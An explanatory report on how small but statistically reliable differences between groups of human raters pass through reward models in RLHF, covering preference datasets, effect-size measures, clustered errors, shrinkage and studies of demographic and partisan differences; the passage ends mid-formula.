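# Small but reliable differences between rater groups, and how far they tilt reward models

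## Preference data, reward models and groups of raters

A large language model starts out predicting the next piece of text. At that stage it makes a poor assistant because it may answer a question and then ramble about something else. Developers correct this in a later phase called post-training, where human opinion is one of their main tools. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like those.

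The people who judge answers, called raters or annotators, differ in age, sex, ethnicity, country and politics. Raters who share such a trait form a rater group, and groups can lean in different directions when they judge the same answers. A difference between groups can be beyond doubt and still be tiny. Whether a small but consistent difference noticeably changes the model trained on the raters' choices depends on what each step of training does to that difference.

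### From a rater's choice to a trained model

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." In one answer, the chatbot talks about the user's faith and the strength it can bring. In the other, which is secular, it reminds the user that healing takes time. Some people prefer the first answer and others the second, and neither choice is an error.

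Suppose a developer shows the prompt and both answers to 100 raters, and 60 of them choose the secular one. Each choice becomes one record in the preference data, containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. The developer trains a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collects preference data and fits a reward model to them, and finally optimises the language model against the reward model.

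The reward model is usually a language model too, altered so that it puts out a single number for a prompt and an answer instead of more text. To connect these numbers with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that the log-odds of preferring one answer equal the difference between the two answers' rewards, which *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) writes in this form:

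ln(p / (1 − p)) = r(A) − r(B)

Here p is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards. The right-hand side is the reward margin. If 60% of raters prefer the secular answer, the fitted margin is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An even split gives a margin of zero, and a split of 75 to 25 gives 1.10. Near an even split, each percentage point of preference changes the margin by about 0.04.

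For each recorded choice, the developer computes −ln σ(m), where the margin m is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) converts the margin back into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of these terms. For the 100 choices in the example, the minimum is at a margin of 0.41 in favour of the secular answer. A larger margin would improve the fit to the 60 raters who chose that answer, but worsen the fit to the other 40 by more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns that the result is a proxy built from comparisons, not an absolute measure.

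The example assumes 100 choices on one prompt, which developers seldom have. In two well-known preference datasets that Zhang and colleagues compare with their own, a single person judged each prompt. The reward model's margin for the grieving user then has to come from choices that other people made about similar prompts. The formula also doesn't include who made each choice, so the model learns a single margin for raters who disagree.

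In the last step the language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Without a brake, the language model can drift into text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and maximise

average reward − λ × KL(trained model, starting model)

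The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model. The larger its weight λ (which Lambert, like many others, writes as β), the closer the two stay. The small margin of 0.41 can therefore push the language model firmly towards the secular answer if λ is small, or leave it almost unchanged if λ is large.

Two shortcuts are common in the research. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. In best-of-N sampling, the developer leaves the language model unchanged, draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

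### Choices, scores and two ways for groups to differ

Raters can also give each answer its own score. The rating format determines which group differences can reach the trained model.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, present PRISM, a public dataset of such scores built from live conversations between people and chatbots. Participants rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but never showed it to them, so that earlier numbers would not anchor later ones. Kirk and colleagues chose scores partly because a researcher can turn scores into rankings but not rankings into scores, and partly because scores record how strongly someone prefers an answer. They concede that scoring is harder than ranking, which adds noise, and that one person's 70 may not mean the same as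 another's.

That last weakness directly affects comparisons between groups. Suppose a rater from one group gives the secular condolence 80 and the spiritual one 70, while a rater from a second group gives them 65 and 55. The second rater gives lower scores, but both raters prefer the secular answer by 10 points. If whole groups differ in this way, they show a level difference, meaning that one group scores all answers higher than the other but ranks them alike. Now suppose the second rater gives the secular answer 65 and the spiritual one 75. The two raters then prefer different answers, and if whole groups differ in this way, they show an order difference.

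A level difference disappears when the developer turns each rater's scores into choices between answers. The Bradley–Terry formula could not represent it anyway because, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every reward leaves every preference probability unchanged. A developer can still reintroduce a level difference by comparing scores from different raters. If generous raters scored one answer and strict raters scored the other, the first answer looks better because of who scored it.

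Two groups of raters can have an order difference even when most raters in both groups prefer the same answer. If 63% of one group and 57% of another choose the secular answer, their choices imply reward margins of 0.53 and 0.28, and this difference matters for training. Most disagreements between rater groups would have to be of this mild kind to count as small.

According to Lambert, developers commonly train on relative choices and keep scores as a side record. Some also ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, for instance on an eight-point scale that runs from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. But they have usually reduced the reply to a binary choice before training, which discards how strongly each rater felt. The strength of a group's preferences is then reflected in the data only to the extent that it affects the share of raters who choose each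 answer.

### Public datasets that record who the raters are

Measuring an order difference requires knowing who made each choice. Much of this work uses PRISM and two other public datasets. Community Alignment, released by Zhang and colleagues, is a collection of choices between answers. DICES (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*) contains safety judgements on whole conversations and has two parts.

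| Dataset | Described by | Raters | Material | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 people, 75 countries | 68,371 scored answers in 8,011 conversations | One per prompt |
| Community Alignment | Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 people, five countries | 233,319 comparisons | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| DICES-990 | Aroyo and colleagues | 173 people, US and India | 990 conversations | 60–70 |
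| DICES-350 | Aroyo and colleagues | 123 people, US (104 after quality checks) | 350 conversations | All raters on every item |

PRISM includes the widest range of raters and describes them in the most detail. Kirk and colleagues recruited participants online in late 2023. Participants reported their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and country, and described their values in their own words. The team matched the United Kingdom and United States samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere it balanced the numbers by region, and by gender where it could. Each participant wrote their own prompts and scored replies from up to four language models, drawn from a pool of 21. The whole sample still leans White, Western and educated, and all participants speak English.

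Because participants chose their own prompts, the conversations are natural but the groups are harder to compare. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people. A difference between older and younger people's average scores may therefore partly reflect the topics they chose. Kirk and colleagues checked this by looking for near-identical prompts from different people. One cluster around "Does God exist?" contained seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Differences between individuals persisted even when the topic was the same, though clusters of that size provide little evidence about groups.

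Community Alignment deals with the problem by giving many raters the same prompts. Its raters come from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity are smaller, with 2,215 people in all. The figure of 15,000 that people sometimes attach to this dataset comes from a separate survey in the same paper, for which the polling firm YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the same five countries.

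For Community Alignment, the team prompted a model to write several answers at once that represent diverse values. It did so because that survey, and a test of 21 language models on the same prompts, had shown that models' answers vary less than people's preferences. YouGov's participants chose among answers that the researchers had curated to express different values, such as religious tradition against secular reasoning, or personal autonomy against economic and physical security, and their choices spread widely within every country. In English, only 41% of the participants' preference scores fell within the range of the models' answers. When the team drew four answers from a model in the ordinary way, 60 to 80% of the sets contained no answer on the traditional side, or none on the security side. If all four answers are secular condolences, raters of different faiths have little to disagree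 about.

The measured difference between two groups of raters depends partly on the answers they were shown. With the same raters, a study that selects contrasting answers will tend to find larger differences than one that uses near-identical answers.

DICES records safety judgments of single conversations rather than choices between two answers. The conversations come from people who were asked to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters marked each one "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" on questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy breaches. If one group marks more conversations as unsafe, this is a level difference. It matters if a developer uses the ratings to decide what a model may say, but it does not translate directly into a reward margin. For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues planned equal numbers of raters across four ethnic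 and three age groups. The 104 raters who passed the quality checks included 21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 25 White and 13 multiracial people. They produced 36,400 rows of ratings, but any claim about a single ethnic group rests on at most 25 people.

### Why such records are rare

Cost is the most obvious reason to use few raters per item. Aroyo and colleagues note that most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per conversation, and that keeping the variety of views in a dataset is often "expensive and laborious". Lambert estimates that one human preference costs about a dollar and sometimes more than ten, and describes a contract of roughly $500,000 as a smaller one. A developer who pays that much wants to cover as many prompts as possible, so having 50 people judge the same prompt looks wasteful unless the disagreement itself is of interest, and for a long time it was not. Aroyo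 and colleagues criticise the habit of treating safety as having one true answer and disagreement among raters as error.

Data vendors' contracts often forbid buyers, by default, to publish the preference data they buy. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose makers had released all their human preference data and the methods they used to collect it. Publication can also put raters' privacy at risk. PRISM links sensitive conversations to detailed personal profiles, and its makers acknowledge that some risk remains even though they replaced names with pseudonyms and prohibit attempts to identify anyone. Older datasets often left out rater identities and demographics. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to test models tuned to individual people but found few datasets with the features they needed, so they recruited 530 of PRISM's original participants again after two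 years.

Lambert lists who the raters are and whether they form a diverse population among the open questions about preference data. Outsiders therefore cannot say which groups supplied the ratings behind a commercial model, or in what shares. Researchers' estimates of the size of group differences come from datasets like these three, and nobody outside the companies can check whether those estimates hold for deployed products.

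### Human ratings beside AI feedback and written principles

In 2026, human choices are one of several sources of feedback used in post-training. For mathematics and code, developers can often use a program to check a model's answers and reward the correct ones. For other tasks, they can ask another language model to compare answers, which by Lambert's estimate costs less than a cent per judgement. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced, the judging model works from a written list of principles. Rubrics serve a similar purpose by listing criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists.

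Human ratings are still used in post-training. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) says post-training has moved well beyond human feedback alone, adding synthetic data made from model specifications and constitutions, but still calls the role of human feedback central. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. According to the November 2026 version of Lambert's account, academic work shows AI preferences performing about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the proportions in which they mix the two are unknown.

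Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but not very biased, while AI preferences are consistent and biased. Replacing human raters with a judging model removes the direct influence of which people were hired. But the judge has usually been through post-training of its own, quite possibly on human choices, and people wrote the principles it applies, so the preferences of particular people may still affect its judgments indirectly.

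## How a difference can be small and still reliable

Suppose two groups of raters choose between a warmer and a cooler answer to a range of prompts. If group A picks the warmer answer 52% of the time and group B picks it 48% of the time, the effect size is 4 percentage points. Whether that difference can be detected depends on how many judgements the percentages are based on. The same 4-point gap can be practically impossible to detect with a few judgements but unmistakable with enough of them.

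### The same gap in a small and a large study

To judge whether chance could have produced the gap, researchers divide it by its standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary if they repeated the study with fresh judgements. Statisticians call the result z. For two groups with n independent judgements each,

z = (p_A − p_B) / √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n )

By convention, a result is statistically significant when z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, because chance alone would produce a z that extreme in only 5% of studies (p = 0.05). With 500 judgements per group, the standard error is 3.2 points and z is about 1.3, which is not significant. With 20,000 per group, the standard error falls to 0.5 points and z rises to 8, which chance alone would produce in fewer than one in a hundred trillion studies.

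The effect size is the same in both studies, at 4 points (0.16 in log-odds, or about 0.09 standard deviations). The extra judgements only narrow the range of plausible gaps, which is −2 to 10 points in the smaller study and 3 to 5 points in the larger one.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates how many judgements it takes to detect a small effect in a simpler case, whether people prefer one language model's answers to another's. If δ is the distance of the win rate from 50%, about 2.63/δ² judgements give a 90% chance of a significant result. Detecting a win rate of 56% takes 731 judgements, and detecting one of 52% takes about 6,600. For a gap between two groups, the same reasoning gives 5.25 divided by the squared gap as the number of independent judgements needed per group, so halving the gap quadruples the number. A gap of 4 points takes about 3,300 per group.

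Many real comparisons are in this difficult range. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer, 17.6% of the well-sampled model pairs that Lee examined had win rates within 10 points of an even split. Lee warns that a non-significant result in such cases reflects too few judgements and is not evidence that the models are equal. This matters even more for rater groups as small as the ethnic groups in DICES-350, where a null result can rule out only large differences.

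### Twenty judgements from one person

The figure of 8 assumed 20,000 independent judgements. In practice, the judgements might come from 1,000 people who judged 20 pairs each, and a person who likes warm answers will tend to pick them repeatedly. That person's twentieth judgement therefore adds less to what we know about the group than a new person's first.

Survey statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between people rather than within them. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the correction, which goes back to Leslie Kish's work in the 1960s. If each person makes B judgements, the variance of the result grows by the design effect:

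design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

With 20 judgements per person and ρ = 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times as large. The standard error is therefore about 1.7 times as large, which lowers z from 8 to 4.7. Even a correlation of 0.1 means that people differ noticeably. Near an even split, their rates of choosing the warmer answer have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points.

How the judgements are spread over people matters a great deal, even when the total per group stays at 20,000:

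| Raters per group | Judgements each | Design effect | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 200 | 20.9 | 1.75 |

More judgements from the same 100 people would hardly help. At ρ = 0.1, one person's judgements, however many, carry no more information than ten independent ones, so z could not exceed 1.79.

Researchers can compute clustered standard errors, which take the resemblance directly from the data, instead of guessing ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies them to related test questions and describes them as a sliding scale between counting a cluster as one observation, when its scores are perfectly correlated, and leaving the standard error unchanged, when they are uncorrelated.

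Ignoring differences between individual annotators can change the findings. *Who and What?* (2026) repeats an analysis by Pei and Jurgens (2023) of POPQUORN, a dataset that records annotators' demographic traits. A model that allowed for differences between items, but not between annotators, gave several significant effects. None of these effects remained significant when the model also gave each annotator a personal baseline. The groups may still differ, but the effects had looked significant because the first model counted repeated judgements by the same person as if they came from different people.

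Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings to measure how much results are distorted by ignoring which ratings came from the same person. They compared a simulated model that matched the human ratings with a copy in which they had randomly altered 30% of the responses. On 5,000 ratings from DICES-350, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 when they kept each rater's judgements together. In a toxicity dataset where the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch, keeping the batches intact raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on half of their metrics.

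### What each measure leaves out

Studies of rater groups report effect sizes in at least seven ways. These measures give very different-looking values for the 52/48 example, assuming each group makes the same number of judgements.

| Measure | Definition | Value at 52/48 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point gap | Difference between the two rates | 4 points |
| Odds ratio | Odds in group A divided by odds in group B | 1.17 |
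| Cohen's d | Difference between group means, divided by the standard deviation within groups | About 0.09 |
| Cramér's V | √(χ² / (N(k − 1))), with N judgements and k the smaller of the numbers of rows and columns | 0.04 |
| η² | Share of the total variance that group membership accounts for | 0.0016 |
| Krippendorff's α | 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance) | Anywhere from 0 to 0.96 |
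| Rank shift | Average number of places between a model's rank in one group and its overall rank | Not defined for one pair |

The percentage-point gap is the easiest measure to read, but it doesn't show where on the scale the gap lies. Going from 48% to 52% is a step of 0.16 in log-odds, while going from 94% to 98% is a step of 1.14. The odds ratio doesn't show how many points the gap covers. A ratio of 1.17 describes both a rise from 48% to 52% and a rise from 1.00% to 1.17%.

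Both can also hide disagreements that cancel out. If group A picks the warmer answer on 70% of medical prompts and group B on 50%, but on an equal number of work prompts the rates are 34% for A and 46% for B, the pooled rates are again 52% and 48%. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, simulate the extreme case, in which men and women disagree in opposite directions about two comments and pooling the comments hides the disagreement completely. They conclude that researchers should never pool annotations across comments when looking for polarisation.

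Cohen's d puts scores and choices on a common scale. For choices, researchers usually obtain it from the odds ratio:

d ≈ ln(odds ratio) × √3/π ≈ ln(odds ratio) × 0.55

The conversion assumes that each choice reflects a hidden strength of preference, and that the rater picks the warmer answer when this strength is above a cut-off. If the strengths follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavy tails, their standard deviation is π/√3, or about 1.81, so a log-odds gap of 0.16 is 0.09 standard deviations. The conversion also assumes that the spread and the cut-off are the same in both groups, and it can mislead if they aren't. For example, if one group chooses more erratically, its share of warmer choices moves towards 50%, and d then indicates a difference in average preference when the groups differ only in consistency. With slider scores like PRISM's, d can come entirely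 from one group giving higher scores overall.

Cramér's V measures association by adjusting the χ² statistic for sample size. In the example, χ² is 1.6 with 1,000 judgements and 64 with 40,000, but V is 0.04 both times. V has no sign, so it doesn't show which group preferred what. It is also a poor measure of differences involving minority groups, because it shrinks when one group is rare. If group B supplied only 5% of the judgements, V would fall to about 0.017 even though the 4-point gap was unchanged.

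The p-value reported with a small V can also be too low. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers to label posts about the 2024 US election. They report χ² = 15.54, p < 0.01 and V = 0.06 for the association between political ideology and the label "Conspiracy", and call the demographic trends overall "statistically reliable but small in size". But the roughly 3,000 sets of labels came from only 34 people, who each labeled about 88 posts. If ρ were 0.1 there too, the design effect would be 9.7 and the corrected χ² about 1.6, well below the 9.5 needed for significance, so the association would still be small but no longer reliable. Their strongest association, with a V of 0.27, would remain significant after the same correction.

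For two groups and two options, η² equals V squared, so small effects look even smaller. Noise in individual choices also adds to the total variance, which keeps η² low even for differences that a developer might care about. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which compares language models with human norms for expressing emotion, reports significant p-values for all its interactions but consistently small values of η². Its researchers ran each prompt 190 times and treated every run as a separate participant.

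Krippendorff's α measures how far raters agree beyond chance. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) gives the usual reading, in which 0 means chance agreement, negative values mean less than that, and 0.80 or more counts as reliable. But α is almost no guide to the size of a gap between groups. If every rater tosses a slightly biased coin on every prompt, the two groups' rates can be 52% and 48% with α at 0. If everyone agrees on 96% of prompts and the groups take opposite sides on the other 4%, the rates can again be 52% and 48%, but with α at 0.96. Group membership explains all the disagreement only in the second case. *GRASP* (2023) therefore uses α for cohesion inside a group and measures agreement across groups separately. α can also be low despite high agreement when a label is rare. Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed 92%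 of the time about "Satire", but α was 0.11 because most of that agreement was on not applying a label that hardly anyone used.

Studies that compare whole models often report rank shift, the number of places a model moves between one group's ranking and another's. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) ranked 28 models from the judgements of 23,404 people and found an average shift of 2.8 places across age groups. Ranks don't show how far apart the models' scores are, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. When scores are nearly tied, a trivial difference in preference can move a model several places. Noise also inflates the average shift, because the measure uses absolute differences. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing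 0.003% of Chatbot Arena votes, a couple among tens of thousands, could change which model came first. The researchers had searched for the most influential votes, so removing as many at random would rarely have the same effect.

### When raters stand in for a population

A significance test also depends on which raters the conclusion is meant to cover. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* advises researchers to decide this when planning a study. Researchers can treat the raters as fixed if no one else will ever do the job, but if the raters represent a wider population, researchers should treat them as a random sample and count the differences among them as part of the uncertainty.

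A developer who wants to know how 100 contractors tilted one reward model can treat those raters as fixed, because it doesn't matter whether another 100 would have leaned the same way. A claim about women or conservatives in general requires treating the raters as random.

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, show how much this choice can matter. They audited their own benchmark, in which eight language models summed up the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated all eight systems on 290 sentences, using a scale from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 judgements with none missing.

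Their analysis of variance uses the F statistic, which divides the variation between systems by an estimate of the noise. A value near 1 means that the systems differ no more than noise would make them. The usual estimate is the residual, which is the variation left after accounting for the sentence, the system, the rater and the interactions between pairs of these. Measured against the residual, the systems differ far more than noise would explain (F = 18.62, p < 10⁻¹⁶).

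The residual is the right error term for testing what these three people think on average, but it doesn't account for the possibility that three other people might favour different systems. The system-by-rater interaction does, because it measures how far raters disagree about which systems are better. Its mean square was 20.25, compared with 11.85 for the systems themselves. Dividing 11.85 by 20.25 gives F = 0.59 and p = 0.76, so the effect of the system is no longer statistically significant.

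The comparisons between individual systems also depend on the unit of analysis. Of the 28 possible pairs, 19 differ significantly when the unit is the sentence and none when it is the rater. Leaving out one rater changed the winner in two of three cases, and one system came first with one pair of raters and last with another. The raters disagreed partly because they treated length differently. One gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, while another gave no significant bonus. Across the panel, an extra emoji was worth 0.16 points, so two were worth nearly as much as the 0.34-point gap between the best and worst systems.

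Sadab and Sakhawat then calculated what it would take to rank the systems reliably. Their reliability coefficient G compares the variance between systems with the variance that raters and sentences contribute:

G = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sr/n_r + σ²_ps/n_p + σ²_psr/(n_p n_r))

Here s stands for systems, r for raters and p for sentences, and n_r and n_p are the numbers of raters and sentences. Only adding raters shrinks the disagreement term σ²_sr. With three raters G is 0.34, and adding sentences alone would never raise it to the conventional 0.8, which would take 27 raters.

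The audit shows that the first test's result is less certain than it seemed, but it doesn't establish that the systems are equally good. A test that rests on three people has little power, and Sadab and Sakhawat acknowledge that their variance estimates are imprecise, so 27 is a rough figure. All three raters were also university-educated and of similar age.

Each rater belongs to only one group, so the gap between groups has to be judged against how much raters differ within a group. A simple way to do this is to compute how often each person chooses the warmer answer and compare these individual rates between the two groups. With 1,000 people per group and 20 judgements each, this again gives z = 4.7. If the conclusion is meant to cover new prompts, the test also has to account for how much the gap varies from prompt to prompt.

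### Many traits, small groups

Datasets such as PRISM record many traits, and each one offers another chance to find a difference. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level on groups that do not differ, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. The models in *Who and What?* contain between 455 and 1,652 effects per dataset, including interactions. If all 1,652 were zero, testing each at the 5% level would produce about 83 significant results.

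The classical remedy is a stricter threshold. Holm's method, which Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos apply to the subgroups of a trait, orders the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. A gap with z = 4.7 would pass even among 1,652 tests. But Holm's method can't correct p-values that were computed with the wrong unit of analysis. In the emoji study, 13 of the 19 significant pairs remained significant under Holm's method, although none was significant with raters as the unit.

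Stricter thresholds also don't prevent exaggeration. In the study with 500 judgements per group, a gap has to exceed 6.2 points to be significant. If the true gap is 4 points, every significant estimate in the right direction overstates it by more than half. Small groups are the most prone to this because their estimates reach significance only when chance inflates them a lot.

Hierarchical models, also called multilevel models, take another approach. They estimate all groups together and assume that the groups' true values scatter around a common average with some spread τ. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, explain the contrast: classical corrections leave each estimate where it is and widen its interval, while a multilevel model moves the estimates towards each other. In the simplest case,

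estimate = average + w × (group's result − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

and SE is the group's standard error. Let τ be 2 points, and let two groups both come out 6 points above the average. A group with 10,000 independent judgements has a standard error of 0.5 points, so w is 0.94 and the estimate is 5.6 points above average. A group with 100 judgements has a standard error of 5 points, so w is 0.14 and only 0.8 points remain. The same observed result leads to different estimates because a small group can easily land 6 points out by luck.

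The model normally estimates τ from the data. Petrova and colleagues give each language model a baseline skill plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, with a separate τ for each trait. They start by assuming that τ is about 0.08 on average, so group adjustments stay small unless the judgements support larger ones. For safety ratings, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) recommends multilevel models for two further reasons. These models account for the dependence among one rater's judgements, and they handle groups of very unequal size and traits that act in combination better than ordinary regression does.

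Shrinkage understates how far small groups differ from average when their views really are unusual. If the group with 100 judgements truly stands 6 points above average, the model will estimate a difference of less than a point until more of its members have been asked. The estimate's standard deviation is still nearly 2 points, and a table that prints only the estimate leaves out this uncertainty and makes the group look almost average.

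## How large the differences between demographic and political groups are

HUMAINE, in which Petrova and colleagues ranked 28 language models, relies on this kind of shrinkage. Its 23,404 participants, from the United States and the United Kingdom, chose their own topics and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, they picked the better model or declared a tie, once overall and once for each of four qualities, such as communication style. The team recruited participants in 22 strata, each combining a country with an age band, an ethnic group or a political party, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per stratum.

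### Rank shifts and the noise in them

Model rankings shifted by an average of 2.8 places across age groups, compared with 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. A Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with older people.

Models' ranks would differ somewhat between groups even if every group had the same preferences. A stratum with 2,200 comparisons provides about 157 for each model, so the standard error of a model's win share (its wins plus half its ties) is roughly 3.8 points. If each stratum's ranking came only from its own comparisons, and the true win shares were evenly spaced between 30% and 70%, neighbouring models would be 1.5 points apart and noise alone would move a model by about two places on average. If the win shares were evenly spaced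 between 40% and 60%, noise would move a model by about three and a half places.

The hierarchical model's shrinkage removes some of this noise, and the results for ethnicity and politics give a rough idea of how much is left. The same analysis, with strata of similar size, produced much smaller shifts for those two traits. Even if the whole 1.3-place shift for ethnicity were noise, and the age shift contained as much, about 2.5 places would remain, because the variances of independent sources add. This is only approximate, because the model sets shrinkage separately for each trait and may have left more noise in the age estimate. Still, noise is unlikely to explain most of the age effect.

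A real shift of 2.8 places can still reflect a modest difference in preference. It corresponds to about 4 percentage points of win share in the first example and 2 in the second, or roughly 0.16 and 0.08 in log-odds. These shifts are measured from the overall ranking, so two age groups on opposite sides of it could be twice as far apart.

The skill adjustments in the HUMAINE model would measure this directly. Leaving ties aside, the model assumes

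ln(P(A wins) / P(B wins)) = 2 × [θ_A − θ_B + (u_A − u_B)/√3]

where θ is a language model's baseline skill and u is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The spread of the adjustments for one trait is τ. At the value of about 0.08 that Petrova and colleagues assumed on average before seeing the data, two age groups' log-odds for the same pair of models would typically differ by 0.19, or about 5 percentage points near an even split. The fitted τ would replace that assumption with a measurement. The paper presents τ as its measure of how much groups differ but reports rank shifts instead of the fitted values. Anyone can estimate them from the dataset, which is public.

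Petrova and colleagues report that people aged 18 to 34 declared a tie overall 9.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for those over 55. They describe this as a 29% rise in indecisiveness, which is a gap of 2.8 percentage points, or 0.28 in log-odds. With about 4,400 comparisons per age band, the gap has a z-score of around 4. Repeated judgements hardly affect that score because most people made only one comparison. The gap varies by question. On how well the models did the task, ties rose from 32% in the youngest group to 39% in the oldest, while on communication style they stayed between 17% and 20% at every age.

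An interaction between traits can account for a large share of variance even when its effects are small. In the US, the interaction between age and ethnicity accounts for 41% of the variation in tie rates across those groups, but the largest single interaction effect is 2.0 points. In the UK, one interaction effect between party and ethnicity is 8.5 points, but some combinations have very few observations, with only 26 from Black supporters of Reform UK.

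All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and sells access to them. The company has a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion that unrepresentative samples hide important differences. This is another reason to want to see the fitted adjustments alongside the more striking rank shifts, though it doesn't invalidate the results.

### Political slant: agreement on direction, an unknown gap in degree

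Petrova and colleagues let people talk about anything, so political disagreements may have had little chance to appear. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall chose topics likely to provoke them, such as the death penalty, school vouchers and transgender rights. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 Americans, who compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 topics and judged which way each answer leaned.

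Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on the direction of the models' slant. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both groups saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived it in the models of seven. Both groups rated the models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, the second most left-leaning. Participants as a whole perceived a slant in OpenAI's models four times as large as in Google's.

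Republicans perceived more slant than Democrats did, but Harrison gives no figure for the gap. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later run with models released by late summer 2025. Republicans again saw more left slant than Democrats did in each of the five major models, though Democrats also saw a left slant in three of them. The essay plots the party averages but doesn't give a number for the gap.

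In a study this large, "Republicans see more" could describe a very small gap. Each participant in the first run made 18 judgements on average. If each party had 4,000 participants and judgements by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the study would have a 90% chance of detecting a gap of only 1.4 percentage points. The real gap may be far larger, but detecting it doesn't show that it is.

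The gap between the parties also depends on how the models answer. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed the models to be neutral, people perceived less left slant, especially Republicans, according to Polarization Research Lab. Republicans had seen more slant to begin with, so the instruction probably narrowed the gap.

The later run also included ratings of quality, which are useful because perceived slant is not the same as preference. Republicans rated right-slanted answers higher than Democrats and independents did, and Democrats rated left-slanted answers higher than the other two groups did. All three groups gave much higher ratings to answers they considered unslanted. If these ratings carry over to choices, most people in both parties would pick a neutral answer over a slanted one, and the parties would be more likely to split when one answer leans left and the other right.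 However, the ratings of slant and quality may not be independent, because people may call an answer slanted when they dislike it.

### Labels for election posts and vaccine comments

Wang and colleagues publish effect sizes for many annotator traits, although only 34 people labelled the study's posts about the 2024 election. Area of residence is associated with all five labels, with Cramér's V between about 0.08 and 0.15. Education is significantly associated with three labels, with V between 0.07 and 0.13. V varies more for political traits. For ideology, it is 0.06 on "Conspiracy" but 0.27 on "Speculation", which centrists applied most often. For party affiliation, V is 0.17 on "Speculation", but only three of the 34 annotators were Republicans.

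To interpret these values, it helps to know what V would be if the traits made no difference at all. With N judgements and a binary label, it would be around

V by chance ≈ √(degrees of freedom × design effect / N)

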